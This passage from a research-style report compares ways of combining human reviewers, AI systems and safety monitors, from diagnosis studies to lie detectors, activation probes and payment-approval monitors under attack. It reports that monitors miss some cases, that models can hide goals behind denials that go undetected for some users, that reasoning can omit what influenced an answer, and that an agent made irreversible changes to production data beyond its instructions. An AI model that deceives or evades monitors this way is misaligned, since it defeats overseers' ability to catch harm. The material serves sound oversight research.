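Combining diagnoses from even a few doctors of similar ability improves accuracy. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, merged ranked lists of possible diagnoses that physicians and medical students had entered separately for online cases. Pairs outperformed individual physicians, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields.

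Mixed groups of people and AI systems have a further advantage because the two tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how far apart in accuracy a person and a classifier can be before a mixed pair loses its advantage. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence. Five types of image classifier did the same task, but the people never saw the classifiers' answers. A statistical model combined the answers afterwards and estimated the correlation between the two partners' confidence, which was about 0.4 for a person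 and a classifier and about 0.7 for two people or two classifiers.

They counted a mixed pair as a success if it outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. Let *h* and *m* measure how clearly the person's and the classifier's confidence separates right labels from wrong ones, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two partners. If both partners' scores are equally noisy, the same measure for the mixed pair is

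√((*h*² + *m*² − 2*ρhm*) / (1 − *ρ*²)).

For two equally good classifiers with correlation *ρ*′, it is

*m*√(2 / (1 + *ρ*′)).

With the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions, *h* must be at least about 72% of *m* for a weaker person to help the classifier more than a second classifier would. On a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would gain more from a second classifier than from a person who is right less than about 88% of the time. In the running example, B's evidence is about half as strong as A's by this measure. If errors overlapped as they did in the experiment, a second opaque classifier as good as A would improve accuracy more than B does, though it would give the clerk nothing to read.

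Confidence ratings also helped. On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their answers, and 74.8% of the time when it also used both partners' confidence and allowed for the categories each tended to confuse. A company that asks a clerk to review a payment should therefore record the clerk's confidence along with the decision.

The formula gives each partner the right weight, so a mixed pair is never less accurate than its better member. A person who sees an AI system's answer before deciding has to judge without the formula how much weight to give that answer.

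### When the person makes the final decision

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations to make results from different tasks comparable.

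| Comparison | Average difference |
| --- | --- |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second comparison is stricter, but it is the right one for a company that already knows A is more accurate than its clerks.

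Two experiments illustrate the last two rows. Both used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the AI's own 73%, so their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. In the other, people identified birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at recognising when to trust it. That is a plausible guess, but the pooled results don't test it directly.

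Most of these experiments let people decide every case, but the best arbitration rules in the running example sent the clerk only one kind of disagreement. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. These combinations outperformed the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the true effect could be from −0.42 to +0.87.

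Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. Results were better on both comparisons when people and AI divided the work. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors in the data are likely.

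In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That association could arise even if no one got better at spotting the AI's mistakes, because when advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy.

### Following advice and judging it

Explanations might make people more willing to follow advice, or better at telling good advice from bad. Only the second effect would help a clerk when the monitors disagree. To distinguish the two effects, an experiment has to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

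Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 457 clinicians. The clinicians worked in 13 US states, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary from the federal health agency AHRQ. They read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Two of the nine cases came without AI advice, as a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023). For six others, the clinicians saw an AI system's predictions, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw highlighted areas of the X-ray as an explanation. Some predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which for instance favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

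The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. The drop was 9.1 points when the model's output came with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. US regulatory guidance had recommended explanations to protect against such errors, but Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that they did not mitigate the harm.

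Readers can check more in a language model's written reasons than in a highlighted X-ray. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested such reasons on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats: the AI's verdict and confidence alone, a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation. Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 and is covered in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

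Members of the public judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanoma or harmless moles, with AI advice that was right on ten and wrong on two. The physicians had to choose the disease from hundreds of possibilities. A classifier made each AI diagnosis, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote reasons to fit that diagnosis.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases to diagnose. One group had no help. The other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its step-by-step reasoning, or its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications. Outside medicine, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the US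 law school admission test.

The table compares advice given with little or no explanation to advice given with reasons. For the study by Jabbour and colleagues, "sound advice" means advice from the standard model, and "faulty advice" means advice from the biased one.

| Experiment | Measure | Sound advice: without → with reasons | Faulty advice: without → with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
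| Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians | Change in accuracy, points | +2.9 → +4.4 | −11.3 → −9.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, public | Change in accuracy, points | +8.6 → +13.4 | −14.6 → −21.1 |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasons | Share who followed the advice | 81–90% → 91–94% | 25–31% → 30% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, LSAT | Share who answered correctly | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

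In the skin study, written reasons made members of the public more willing to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The reasons still raised their average accuracy because the AI was right in 10 of the 12 cases. Based on these figures, written reasons would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

That condition can fail badly when the monitors disagree. When B flags a payment that A has cleared, B is right about once in 1,650 cases, so reasons that only made the clerk more willing to believe B would produce almost nothing but false alarms. When A flags a payment that B has cleared, B is right 96% of the time, but the few frauds it misses are expensive. At a cost ratio of 100, sending these payments to the clerk costs 625, compared with 949 for stopping them all. If B's clearance lowered the clerk's sensitivity from 90% to about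 81%, the saving would disappear. Even without reasons, wrong advice lowered the public's accuracy by more than that, although a clerk would also see A's conflicting flag.

The physicians in the skin study seemed to resist wrong advice, but they had little accuracy to lose, since their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more, which is better evidence that expertise helps. The physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 percentage points with written reasons and 25.8 with the verdict alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written reasons, which could help a reviewer decide when to ask for a second opinion.

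Spitzer and colleagues say step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists by making them better at judging the advice. Radiologists who saw it were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. But both groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often, so the figures don't show that the reasoning helped them catch errors. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage on the cases where the diagnoses and explanations were equally sound in every format. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

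Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses. When its first suggestion was wrong, they followed it between 63% and 80% of the time. These percentages are rough because the 20 cases included only a handful of wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses.

The LSAT experiment is the clearest case of reasons helping people judge advice. The reported percentages imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and people who also saw a language model's reasons scored 72.5%. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%. Even with the language model's reasons, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

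The difference between tasks fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can verify them. Someone answering an LSAT question has the whole question on the page and can check each step of an argument against it. A member of the public who reads that a mole has an irregular border may not know how irregular a harmless mole can be. Similarly, a person can check the extra $63 on the invoice, but would find it harder to verify a claim that a supplier's message sounds manipulative.

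The same explanation can also be more useful to some experts than to others. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists saw an AI's verdicts with and without an account of the features behind them. With the explanation, average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% in one part of the study and from 84.0% to 86.3% in the other. But only 34 dermatologists improved, while 22 stayed the same and 20 did worse. An earlier experiment with 116 clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that such explanations increased trust and confidence, but this isn't evidence that the clinicians had become better at spotting the AI's errors.

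Citations don't stop people from accepting wrong advice either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gave 46 physicians a language model's answers to questions about skin disease, along with the passages it cited. The invitations did not mention that some of the answers and citations were wrong. Over 736 paired decisions, the physicians became more accurate overall but also adopted some of the wrong answers.

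These results are a reason not to have a language model explain monitor A's verdicts. In the skin study, GPT-4V wrote explanations that supported whatever diagnosis the classifier had produced. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape and colour as signs of cancer. Such explanations would make A look transparent without giving the clerk a reliable way to catch its mistakes.

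A company can reduce the monitors' influence by asking the clerk to decide before seeing their verdicts. In the skin study, physicians who saw the AI's advice first were more likely to defer to it completely. Among those who saw written reasons, the share who did so was 19 percentage points higher, but the order made no difference to final accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which draws on data from existing experiments, including the one with 116 clinicians, goes further and recommends combining independent human and AI judgments statistically instead of offering the AI's answer as advice. This method would suit a company with enough past cases to work out how much weight to give each judgment, but the clerk would have to investigate each payment without B's help.

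### Limits of simulated cases

Simulated cases may understate what people can contribute. Participants usually see the same photograph or description as the AI, so they have little chance of discovering a decisive fact that the AI lacks. The physicians in the skin study, for example, could not examine patients or ask about their history. A clerk at work can phone the supplier, which may help more than any explanation from B.

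In other ways, the simulations probably overstate how well people would do in practice. Half the lesions that the public saw were melanomas, and the AI was wrong on one case in six. Frauds are far rarer among the flags that only B raises. A session of 12 or 20 cases also can't show whether a clerk would still read those flags carefully after the first thousand, or whether people would, over months of use, learn a monitor's weaknesses or gradually stop checking it.

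Participants also risk nothing if they are wrong, whereas a clerk might fear blame for letting through a fraud that A had flagged, and so agree with A more often than the evidence warrants. Nobody in these experiments tried to manipulate the explanation. A thief who writes a false invoice supplies some of the text that a language-model monitor reads, and may be able to shape the explanation the clerk sees.

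Tests of an AI system by itself are a poor guide to how well people will do when they use it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used other sources. Participants who used a model had to describe the case to it themselves and decide what to take from its replies.

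Many of these studies used GPT-4 or models of similar age. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people may find their remaining mistakes harder to spot.

A company can run a more relevant experiment on its own clerks by mixing invented frauds into their normal work. It would show the clerks B's reasons in a random half of the cases and count errors separately for right and wrong verdicts. The company would need roughly 260 invented frauds in each half to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 81%, the point at which the clerk's review stopped saving money.

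## Tests of language-model monitors against each other

Tests without human participants can run two monitors on the same thousands of outputs and count how often each is right. Most of these tests pair an opaque monitor with one that is different but not transparent, such as a second model that returns only a score. They are therefore better evidence about whether adding a weaker monitor helps than about whether readable reasons help.

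### When a model's answer contradicts a probe

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied an early version of the problem by comparing two ways of getting answers to factual questions from a language model. One was to ask the model and measure the probability it gave each answer, and the other was to train a linear probe on its activations to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The study used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are tiny by today's standards, and three sets of questions, covering general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

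| Questions | Model | Asking | Probe | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | No gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | No gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate in every comparison, but Liu and colleagues found few cases where it was confidently right and the model's answer was confidently wrong. Some researchers had read such accuracy gaps as a sign that models hold the right answer internally but give a wrong one, which would make these cases common. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was uncertain. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many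 errors.

Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk about the study, Casper (2023) attributed this to the probe having learned from many labelled examples, while the model had seen none. When the researchers also trained GPT-2 XL on labelled examples, its answers were 6.9% more accurate than the probe's on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ.

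Liu and colleagues combined the two by taking a weighted average of their probabilities, with the weight chosen on 500 separate examples. This improved on the probe in four of the six cases. The weaker signal, the model's answer, was not transparent because it came without reasons. It helped because the model was sometimes confident and right where the probe was unsure.

*A False Average* (2026) repeats the caution for newer monitors. When a probe outperforms a monitor's stated verdict, the paper recommends at least a simple check of the monitor's behaviour before concluding that the monitor has hidden knowledge. The check is inconclusive when the monitored action is ambiguous.

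### Two lie-detection studies from 2026

Nineteen teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest to detect lies by AI models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said when nothing pushed it to lie. Detectors on one leaderboard could read the conversation, question the model and use a judge model with 9 billion parameters. Detectors on the other could also read the suspect model's internal state.

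The research group EleutherAI, whose team led for most of the month, described its method afterwards. Without access to internals, the detector worked in three steps:

1. The judge answered the user's question itself, without seeing the suspect model's reply.
2. It rewrote the reply as a numbered list of factual claims.
3. It chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the order of the options swapped.

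For the other leaderboard, EleutherAI showed the suspect model its own reply and asked whether the reply was accurate and honest. The detector gave the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" the same weight as the judge's score. It used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no claims to check.

The average AUROC was 0.926 without internals and 0.945 with them, so a small model achieved most of this performance by reading text alone. For one of the six pairings of model and dataset, adding internals lowered the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.905. The gain was larger at the thresholds EleutherAI had set, where balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared) rose from 0.832 to 0.890.

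Probes did badly when used alone on unfamiliar data. The organisers' three baseline probes for the second leaderboard averaged between 0.57 and 0.64, compared with 0.76 for a simple judge. EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wider collection of datasets, and each probe scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset. A company that gave such a probe a fixed weight in a combined score would do worse on those datasets than if it had ignored the probe.

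These scores come from a public leaderboard where teams could submit every half hour. Another team reached about 0.95 and 0.97 on the last day. The organisers reserved a hidden test set for the final ranking, which was still pending when EleutherAI wrote.

EleutherAI's judge resembles monitor B more than most, because a person could check its numbered list of claims. But its score came from a preference between two letters, and the contest ranked entries only by accuracy, not by how much the list helped a reader. EleutherAI also notes that most of the contest's lies were about checkable facts. An agent that misleads by omission may not make any false claims for the judge to find.

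*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) compared specialised lie detectors with general models. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled replies from eight model families in 12 settings, such as denying an ability or agreeing with a user's mistake. They trained Gemma 3 models to classify each reply as a lie or not with a single letter. On the kinds of lie included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above the scores of the same models when prompted without training.

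Larger models that were only prompted often did better than the trained detectors, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99. Models were also better at judging a conversation as an outsider than at answering "did you lie?" about their own replies. As outsiders, they wrote a rationale before giving a score, while the trained detectors produced only a letter. The monitor with readable reasons was therefore often more accurate on unfamiliar lies. This may be due more to its size than to its reasons, and Hopkins and colleagues did not measure whether the rationales were faithful. They also had trouble deciding what counted as a lie, and a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of their labels.

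### What the text cannot settle

A monitor that gives checkable grounds has to find them in the record. *Telling FIBS* includes tests in which nobody could tell from the record whether the model was lying. Two versions of a model both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one version had it. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false alarm rate of 3%.

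Results for other hidden goals varied more. Across eight specially trained models, *Telling FIBS* reports an AUROC above 0.90 for five and only 0.63 for the worst. One model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, so a company that checked only conversations with free users would clear the model. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user.

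On ordinary sabotage, where an agent's actions leave traces, the gap was small. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The researchers warn that false alarms may still be a problem in real use.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal influences that its final answer omits, but it doesn't always. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined models that had followed misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint, the final answer did not. In 11.8% of all the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

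This limits how much a company can learn from B's clearance. If evidence of a particular kind of harm could not appear in anything B reads, B would clear the output whether or not it was unsafe. The clearance would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would give no reason to doubt a flag from A.

Such cases may be a small part of what activation monitors catch. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the activations from the original run. Others read the same model's activations as it processed an altered copy of the conversation, with a paraphrased prompt, a different format or an added introduction.

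Access to the original run improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best altered copy. With Qwen3-14B, for example, AUROC was 0.96 for the original, 0.95 for the reformatted copy and 0.88 for the paraphrase. Most of the monitors' success therefore did not depend on traces of the original computation. The original run's advantage was larger for prompts where a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour, because the altered copy then describes a decision the model might not have made.

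### Sending uncertain cases to a second monitor

Running a large language model on every output takes a lot of compute, so McKenzie and colleagues used one only for a fixed share of the conversations, those with probe scores closest to the median. For these, they averaged the model's score with the probe's. All other conversations kept the probe's score.

The probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor, so total computation depends almost entirely on the share of cases sent to the language model. McKenzie and colleagues found that this arrangement outperformed either monitor alone for the same amount of computation, even when the language model was small and less accurate than the probe. Sending the cases with the highest or lowest probe scores to the language model, or replacing the probe's score with the language model's, worked less consistently.

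The language models in this test returned a probability without reasons, so the weaker monitor was different from its partner but not transparent. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the gain to the two monitors making different kinds of error. *Constitutional Classifiers++* likewise reports that a probe's scores overlapped less with those of a separate classifier than two such classifiers' scores did with each other.

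Selecting cases near the median made sense because half the test conversations were high-stakes. It would fail in the running example, where A flags only the top 1.1% of outputs. If the company sent the middle 10% of A's scores to a second monitor, all 10,000 of those outputs would be well below A's threshold. The company should instead select outputs with scores near the threshold.

Even then, the second monitor would never receive the cases where A is confidently wrong. CoDoC had the same weakness when it divided scans between a diagnostic system and doctors. This kind of routing saves money by skipping the second check on some cases, which leaves many disagreements undiscovered.

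A reader could easily correct some of the probe's errors. In a summary of their work, McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, which the probe rated as high-stakes. They also found that adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting to the probe's training data raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. Adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language models they tested. A company with a similar probe might gain more from an afternoon spent labelling examples than from a second monitor.

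Other attempts at combining signals have had mixed results. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim gave a language-model monitor access to a probe's scores and described the improvement as "weak but encouraging". *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) tested trained combinations of signals for detecting made-up answers. Combining every kind of signal beat the best single signal in 18 of 20 settings, while combining only signals based on the probabilities a model assigned to its own words did so in 11. None of these signals came with reasons a person could check.

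### Counting sources instead of votes

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) pairs an opaque monitor with a readable rule, but only on a toy grammar task. Each sentence contains two names, one of which appears twice, and the answer is the other name. The opaque monitor used features extracted from a model's activations, and it raised more false alarms when the sentences changed. The rule looked for the repeated name. Requiring both to flag eliminated false alarms, while accepting a flag from either was no better than using the activation monitor alone. Because the rule practically defines the right answer, the test provides little evidence about rules that cover only part of a problem.

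In a larger test, described in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) built twelve monitors from four small language models to check proposed payments. Each monitor read one of three sources: the supplier's invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website. It compared the payment with its source, field by field, and approved or refused it. The rules for combining the monitors used only these verdicts, so the test measures the benefit of combining different monitors but not the benefit of being able to read their reasons. Zanolini tested the monitors under attack and recorded which ones failed together.

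Almost all the errors in which monitors approved a fraud came from the four that read the same source, but the errors in which they refused a correct payment were spread across all three sources. In the worst cases, eight to ten of the twelve monitors refused the same correct payment.

Suppose the four monitors reading the invoice approve a fraudulent payment and the other eight refuse it. Only two monitors approve a genuine payment, one reading the invoice and the other reading the company's record. A rule that counts all votes equally can't release the genuine payment without also releasing the fraudulent one, which has more approvals. A rule that requires approvals from monitors reading at least two different sources releases the genuine payment and blocks the fraudulent one.

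Zanolini fixed the hypotheses and criteria in advance and compared the rules on new payments and attacks.

| Rule for releasing a payment | Correct payments blocked |
| --- | --- |
| Approval from at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Votes weighted by past accuracy | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number of approvals | 33.2% |
| Simple majority | 57.1% |

The first two rules both let through 0.1% of frauds. The weighted vote used the log-odds weights that are best for independent judges. It did worse because these monitors' errors were not independent, and a monitor's past accuracy does not show which other monitors will fail on the same cases.

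The two-source rule still failed Zanolini's worst-case test. In one attack, ten of the twelve monitors refused correct payments, and the two that approved them both read the invoice. A fraud that only invoice readers approve can produce the same verdicts, so no rule based on the twelve verdicts was both safe and workable against every measured attack.

Zanolini then added a thirteenth monitor, a plain and fully transparent rule engine that compares the payment's details with the company's record. In the case where the other twelve had failed, it supplied an approval from another source. With this monitor added, a safe and workable rule existed for all the measured attacks. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

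The rule engine would have helped much less if it had been just one more vote, because a mistaken majority could have outvoted it. It was useful because it checked a separate record and its verdict depended only on whether the details matched. Nobody read its reasons during the test, so the result supports including a simple monitor but not the claim that people decide better when they can read a monitor's reasons.

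Stronger models made the choice of rule less important. In a further comparison, whose criteria Zanolini had not fixed in advance, monitors built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made no errors under any rule that required two of the three sources. But requiring all three to approve stopped 31% of correct payments.

All these results come from one invented payment task and concern facts that a monitor can check against records. Zanolini concedes that if all three sources were structured records, three rule engines could do the job without a language model. But an invoice may be an email, and a rule engine can't judge a contract clause or a change to a program. A payment for a planted order would also pass, as in the dental practice. Researchers in AI control, who study how to oversee a model that may be working against its operators, often propose layers of monitors backed by a limited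 number of human audits.

### Whether two monitors' scores mean the same thing

Some disagreements arise only because two monitors use the same scale differently. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, 16 language models rated 2,904 records of coding agents' work on a scale from 1 (no problem) to 10 (catastrophic). Apollo had inserted the failures in these records, such as exposed passwords or unwanted deletions, and produced reference ratings with a more elaborate process that used information about what had been inserted.

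In one case, an agent had to fix a bug and write tests, but also ran a full production process that made hard-to-reverse changes to real data. The reference rating was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another case, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference rating was 2, but the models' ratings ran from 1 to 8, with Opus 4.8 at 3 and GPT-5.5 at 7. If a company flagged everything rated 7 or higher, GPT-5.5 would flag the first case correctly and the second wrongly, while Opus 4.8 would flag neither.

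The structured reasons these monitors wrote help explain their disagreement. Sonnet 4.6 noted that the agent exceeded its instructions but dismissed the violation as minor because the fix worked. A clerk who read this would see that the monitors agreed about what happened and differed over how serious it was. That is a question for the company's policy, and investigating the case further would not answer it.

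Apollo Research found that averaging ratings from different companies' models worked better than asking one model several times, since repetition leaves a model's bias in place. The correlation between errors was as high as 0.78 for pairs of Claude models and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The gains from averaging were small, with a rank correlation with the reference ratings of 0.90 for the best single model and 0.92 for the best group of three. Apollo chose that group on the same data it used for the comparison. It also warns that language models produced the reference ratings, so a high correlation partly means agreement with other models.

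Monitors that score on incompatible scales can be compared by setting each one's threshold to give the same false alarm rate. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, did this for monitors that read a chat model's activations to detect harmful requests. They tested 38 versions on 15 models, using 2,248 requests worded so that harmful ones looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. The models typically refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor to flag as many harmless requests as the model had refused.

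| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent Guard, which reads activations | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 0.81 | 39.5% |

The activation monitors in this table read the model's state at the end of the request. AUROC was a poor predictor of how many requests a monitor would catch at this threshold. The linear probe and Llama Guard 3 had the same AUROC, but Llama Guard 3 caught a quarter more requests. The word-count classifier had a much higher AUROC than Latent Guard but caught no more requests.

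The word-count classifier is the most transparent of the four, since a person can look up the weight of every word and pair of words. Its ranking was better than the published Latent Guard's in all 15 models, so a company can't assume that an opaque monitor is more accurate. The weights would not help a clerk much, though, because a high weight on "poison" explains the score without showing whether the person asking wants to get rid of rats.

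Latent Guard did better when it read the activations just before the model's reply, catching 44% of the harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals. But its score there mostly followed the model's decision about whether to refuse. And some of the extra catches were refusals that the researchers' automatic labels had missed. In a check of 135 replies labeled as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help.

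A monitor that follows the model's decision is of little use as a second opinion. It can detect a tendency to refuse that doesn't show in the reply, but it will miss a harmful request that the model has no tendency to refuse. When the monitor and the model both treat a request as safe, the company learns little more than it would from the model alone.

Matched thresholds also go out of date. Companies often modify a model after training a probe on it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how well probes perform if they are left unchanged after such modifications. Duan tested two small models and probes for four targets: harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal information and requests the model should refuse. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop.

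Compressing the model by storing its numbers less precisely caused a large drop in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused a large drop in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Large drops were most common in probes for personal information, at 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. At a 1% false alarm rate, the typical probe for harmful requests lost ten percentage points of sensitivity across all the updates.

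If a loss of that size lowered A's sensitivity in the running example from 95% to 85%, A would miss 15 unsafe outputs instead of 5. B would flag 9 of them if it still caught 60% of A's misses. Blocking on B's flag alone would then be justified if a miss were at least about 550 times as bad as a false alarm, down from about 1,650. A company that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad should therefore let B block on its own after such an update, even though B has not improved.

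Duan could usually reverse the damage by adjusting the updated model's activations to line up with the old ones, which required no new labels. This repaired all 111 probes in the repair test that needed it. But a company has to know that a probe needs repair, so after fine-tuning the agent it should retest A on labelled cases before letting A overrule B again. A payment rule doesn't read activations, so fine-tuning the agent can't break it in this way, though the agent may start producing payments that the rule handles less well.

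## How hospitals and AI companies handle disagreement in practice

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists separately read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), a practice called double reading. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration (in Germany, a consensus conference) to decide whether to recall her for more tests. Several countries have now added an AI system. The AI corresponds to monitor A, because it may mark a suspicious area but does not explain what is wrong with it. A radiologist corresponds to monitor B, and often acts as the arbitrator too.

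### Who decides when two readers disagree

In German breast screening, either of the two radiologists who read a mammogram can send the case to a consensus conference, where both meet with a head radiologist. Only the conference can recall the woman for further tests. Most British screening centres either send only disagreements to arbitration or also review the cases that both readers want to recall.

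*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023) measured how accurate arbitrators are on the cases that reach them. The arbitrators caught 91.2% of the cancers but recalled 47.5% of the women without cancer. The clerk in the running example caught a similar share of frauds, 90%, but wrongly stopped only 5% of safe payments.

A clerk with the arbitrators' error rates and the same price per review would save money in only one of the four rows of the earlier table, where a miss is 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The comparison is a little unfair because arbitrators see only cases that somebody already found suspicious, and a recall leads to more tests rather than treatment. But the first readers in the same data recalled only 2.3% of healthy women, so a company that tests its clerks on ordinary payments could badly underestimate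 their false alarm rate on disputed ones.

An AI system can replace one of the two readers in this process, or it can sort cases so that only some get a second reader. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), it acts as a third reader, and any case it gives its top risk score goes to the consensus meeting, whatever the radiologists thought. The German study described next gave the AI less authority.

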